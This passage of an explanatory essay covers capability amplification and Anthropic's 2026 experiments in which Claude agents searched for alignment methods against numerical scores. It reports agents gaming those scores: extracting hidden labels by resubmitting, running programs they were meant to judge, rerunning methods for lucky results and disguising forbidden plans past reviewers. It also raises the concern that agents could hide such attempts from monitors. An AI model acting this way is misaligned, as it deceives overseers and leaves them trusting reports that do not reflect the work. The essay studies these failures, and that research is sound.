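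The expert's answers contain no reasoning, so the solver can find new strategies for reaching the same kinds of answers. It has less room to produce new kinds of answers. If it wrote an answer that was better than the expert's but recognisably different, the critic would correctly identify it as the solver's, and the solver would receive no reward. The method also needs an expert answer to every training question, so it cannot be used to train on unsolved problems.

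### AlphaGo Zero without a winner

In October 2017, soon after AlphaGo Zero appeared, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that its training method could work on tasks without a score. His post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, focuses on the cycle in which a slow search improves on the network's moves and the network then learns to propose the better moves directly.

Capability amplification uses the same cycle with a different slow step. A model answers questions quickly but not very well. To answer a hard question better, a procedure calls the model many times, perhaps to split the question into parts, answer each one and combine the results, or to think for longer. The model then learns to give that better answer in a single call, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

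This appealed to Christiano because it doesn't need a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully captures what people want. It does need a way to make a model more capable while preserving its good intentions. He thought letting the model think for longer might do that, if its intentions were good enough to begin with, but that a tree search for some simple goal in the real world would not. In another post that year, he put the chance that this basic strategy could eventually train harmless state-of-the-art systems at "perhaps as high as 50%".

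When Christiano (2019) reposted the comparison on LessWrong, Charlie Steiner commented that Go differs because somebody eventually wins, and the result stops the network's predictions from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general.

A simple calculation shows how much the result of the game can matter. Suppose each round of training makes an evaluator overrate a certain kind of solution by one more point out of 100. With nothing to correct it, the error reaches 50 points after 50 rounds. Now suppose that at the end of each round, real results remove a fifth of the total error. The error e then changes from one round to the next according to

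e(new) = 0.8 × (e + 1)

and it settles at 4 points, however many rounds follow. The correction is weak and never removes the error completely, but it stops the error from growing.

An evaluator trained on easy problems gets no such correction on hard ones. In Sun's experiment, the process evaluator was trained on levels 1 to 3 and then stayed fixed while the solver trained against it, so it could not learn from the solver's later mistakes. Retraining the evaluator on solutions it had approved would not help much, because that would treat its false accepts as correct.

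Moving up in small steps may partly solve the problem. Burns and colleagues had a small model label data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for a still larger one. This improved results on chess puzzles, but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all with reward modelling. Smaller steps reduce the error at each stage, but errors still carry over from one stage to the next.

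Outside results correct an evaluator only on the kinds of cases they cover. The rules of Go scored millions of KataGo's training games correctly, but the program still misjudged ring-shaped groups because they rarely came up. For a task without a checker, people could study a sample of the hard solutions closely, or carry out some of the proposals and see what happens. To correct an evaluator that underrates unfamiliar strategies, the sample would have to include solutions the evaluator rejected, which a search normally discards.

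## Automated alignment research: a numerical score for an open-ended problem

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, even when the systems are too capable for people to check all their work. It has no automatic check like the rules of Go or the Lean kernel, and its researchers often disagree about which existing work is good. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which Claude agents used a numerical score to search for better alignment methods. In both, people first had to narrow a loosely defined problem until a program could score the solutions.

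### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the weak-to-strong problem that Burns and colleagues posed in 2023. The agents had to train a student model with 4 billion parameters using labels from a teacher model with 0.5 billion. Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the student only matches the teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

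The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing ideas, training models and sharing their findings on a forum. They submitted predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The whole search cost about $18,000.

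The comparison favours the agents, who had far more working time and unlimited submissions. Every submission used the same test set, so the search could also pick out methods that happened to suit that set.

The researchers gave each agent a different but vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed workflow also made results worse. Without one, the agents tended to test an idea with a small experiment before starting a full training run. They could also use the training logs to find that a method had failed because of a bad setting, fix the setting and try again. An evolutionary search that uses only the score might abandon the whole approach after the same failure.

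### A score that needs no labels

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies on the fact that a preference shouldn't depend on the order of the replies. Let p be the probability the student gives to the first reply being better, and p′ the probability it gives to the first reply after the two swap places. A consistent student has p = 1 − p′. The method makes small random changes to the student's parameters and favours those that raise the average of

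(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

The first factor rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.2, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that prefers whichever reply comes first might have p = p′ = 0.9, which gives only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The agents built this automatic checker for themselves, but it is only a proxy, because a student that is confidently and consistently wrong would get a perfect score. The method therefore starts by training on the weak teacher's labels, giving more weight to examples where those labels agree with a pattern in the student's internal activity. It repeats the whole process 16 times and combines the results.

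The agents used techniques that were already familiar. Researchers had used consistency to find a model's beliefs, and random changes to parameters are a standard optimisation method. Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive, but call a few "alien". Their example of an alien idea, which had a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of the data, judged partly by whether similar examples have the same label. The combination surprised Wen and colleagues, although it uses standard statistical tools. They did not compare the ideas with earlier papers to measure novelty, so the evidence that the agents combined known techniques in new ways is stronger than the evidence that they invented a new kind of method.

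### Shortcuts and failed transfer

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new prediction was right. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries, but new tricks appeared after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

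The researchers then tried two methods from the chat task on mathematics and code, allowing changes only to their settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's own initial judgements, which were much weaker there.

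A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method it tested the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. The researchers suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. One trial of one method is little evidence about whether other methods would transfer, but it shows that a high score on small models does not guarantee a clear gain on a larger one.

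### Ten measurable failures

The second experiment covered a wider range of problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

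Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark gets zero.

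| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by agents' best method | Hours to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 14.5 |
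| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape its text | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% | 7.4 |

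The agents never saw the benchmark questions and could not use a stronger model to write training data. For each failure, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The researchers then tested selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model holds adversarial conversations with another and a judge rates the second model's behaviour. Most of the improvement persisted, including on models up to 4.7 times larger.

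A method also had to preserve general abilities, but the check for this detected only large losses. The ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check missed these drops because each test was too small to distinguish them from noise.

### When the score stopped tracking safety

Using several benchmarks for each failure mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap there. On two others, the method widened the gap by 12% and closed 2% of it, respectively, although it did well on a fourth. On jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a single benchmark, and their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on unseen benchmarks.

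Higher scores didn't always mean safer behaviour, even with the full set. On Petri's deception scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' rankings scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. Moving from the middle of the rankings to the top therefore brought no measurable improvement in the audit.

In a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, the score came from Petri itself and covered ten kinds of harm. The best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but it and every submission that scored between the two were rejected under the researchers' rules because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. A search against the audit alone would have chosen a less helpful model, but the researchers had anticipated this problem and added a separate check.

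They also looked for deliberate cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

Finally, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The result covered only the ten measured failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others.

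### Untested human ideas against the best of 150

For the human comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers could not test their ideas and revise them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. The geometric mean also puts untested ideas at a severe disadvantage, because the whole score is zero if any one benchmark does not improve. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

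The averages can also mislead. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents averaged 85% over several runs and six human ideas averaged 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The agents needed 9.7 hours of trials to overtake the best human idea on deception, and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. On these two problems, their advantage seems to have come more from testing than from better first guesses.

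A further experiment tested whether human ideas help the agents. Thirty runs began with one of the human proposals, and 30 began with the agents' own choice. The two groups reached similar scores.

### Published techniques, refined

The agents mostly refined methods from the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published approach. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

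The best human and agent methods for reducing deception both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked neutrally. The agents usefully refined this known method by adding pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, such as Canberra or Sydney being Australia's capital. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, which stopped it from learning to contradict everything.

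Chen and colleagues asked language models to rate from 1 to 100 how surprising each idea was, given earlier work. Human ideas averaged 42, the agents' winning methods 36 and their typical proposals 33. These ratings come from learned evaluators, all of them Claude models, so small differences mean little.

The search produced less familiar ideas when the researchers asked for them. In two extra runs, agents could train a method only if a judge rated its surprise above 60. On sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, but the new method did worse in the Petri audit. On power seeking, the best score stayed at 41%, but the new method was much safer in the audit. Agents guided only by the usual score had no reason to look for that method, because a conventional one scored just as well.

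### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

*Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, had already considered which parts of alignment research AI systems could take over. It distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate them. "Number go up" research has a clear quantitative measure. Normal science has experiments, but people must still interpret them and decide what to try next. Conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or judging an overall safety plan, has no experiments or formal proofs to settle it, so people can only think and argue about it.

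Carlsmith lists improving weak-to-strong generalisation in the first group, and both Anthropic experiments belong there. Their success supports his optimism about that group. The agents also did some normal science, designing experiments and diagnosing failures, but the score was still the test of which results counted.

People also did conceptual work in the experiments. They decided that a 0.5-billion-parameter model teaching a 4-billion-parameter one resembles people supervising a system smarter than themselves, and a PGR of 0.97 cannot show whether that comparison holds. They also decided that excessive refusal shouldn't count as safety. If nobody has discovered a failure and built a benchmark for it, agents have no score to improve.

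Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research will help with conceptual research by testing ways to evaluate it. Anthropic defends its choice of problem similarly, arguing that a general weak-to-strong method could help train agents to judge research that has no score. This remains unproven, because the result on code was uneven and there was no significant gain on Sonnet 4.

### Whether judging research is easier than doing it

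Jan Leike, the best-known advocate of automating alignment research, co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy, human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Leike later co-wrote the weak-to-strong study at Anthropic. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Jan Leike* records his claim that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it, which would allow people to supervise work they could not have produced.

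The weak-to-strong experiment gives him some support. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them. But they could do so because the ideas were still fairly conventional. They also failed to foresee any of the ways the agents would exploit the score. They concluded that designing evaluations is replacing proposing ideas as the main difficulty in alignment research.

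The volume of output is another problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from the organisation Arcadia Impact, in which each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, described in dense jargon. Researchers who read these records often formed wrong or biased impressions. Even if judging one idea is easier than inventing it, judging everything a team of agents produces can be too much work. In Chen's experiment, other copies of Claude did most of the reading.

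Carlsmith adds that a colleague's work is easier to judge partly because reviewers usually know the colleague is trying to do it well. They can't assume this of an agent that disguises a forbidden plan to get it past them. So far, Claude's written reasoning has tended to reveal such attempts, which gives people some evidence about the process as well as the result. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to maximise its score might hide these attempts.

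### Errors that evaluators share

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that the most serious errors may be the ones reviewers miss. Training agents to satisfy reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes or use arguments that people cannot assess. Copies of a model share their training, so many of them may make the same mistake, though human researchers have shared biases too.

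Shared errors matter most when people combine many results into one judgement that a system is safe. Several studies that agree are much weaker evidence if they all rest on one assumption that hides the danger, just as two checkers written by the same team can share a mistake.

Such errors were possible in both experiments. In the weak-to-strong work, people found shortcuts on mathematics and code that also succeeded on the test sets, even though these were chosen to differ from the training data, with mathematics questions from another source and harder coding questions. In Chen's study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, ran the audits and judged the conversations. If they all had the same blind spot, they could miss the same error at every stage. The public benchmarks provide some independence, and the results do not show that such an error occurred, but an audit by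 people or unrelated models would be a stronger test.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter gives an example from aviation in the 1980s and 1990s. Aircraft flew into the ground because pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing, even though the autopilots did exactly what the specification required. More tests against the specification could not have revealed this problem. It took researchers from outside the engineering teams to identify it.

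Another commenter, responding to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, warns that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate than research on AI capabilities. A mistaken idea about capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, and developers can try again. For alignment, people who may be wrong make the final judgement, and some failures may be permanent. Chen and colleagues suggest turning each newly discovered failure into an automatic evaluation, which would help with failures that people notice in time to correct.
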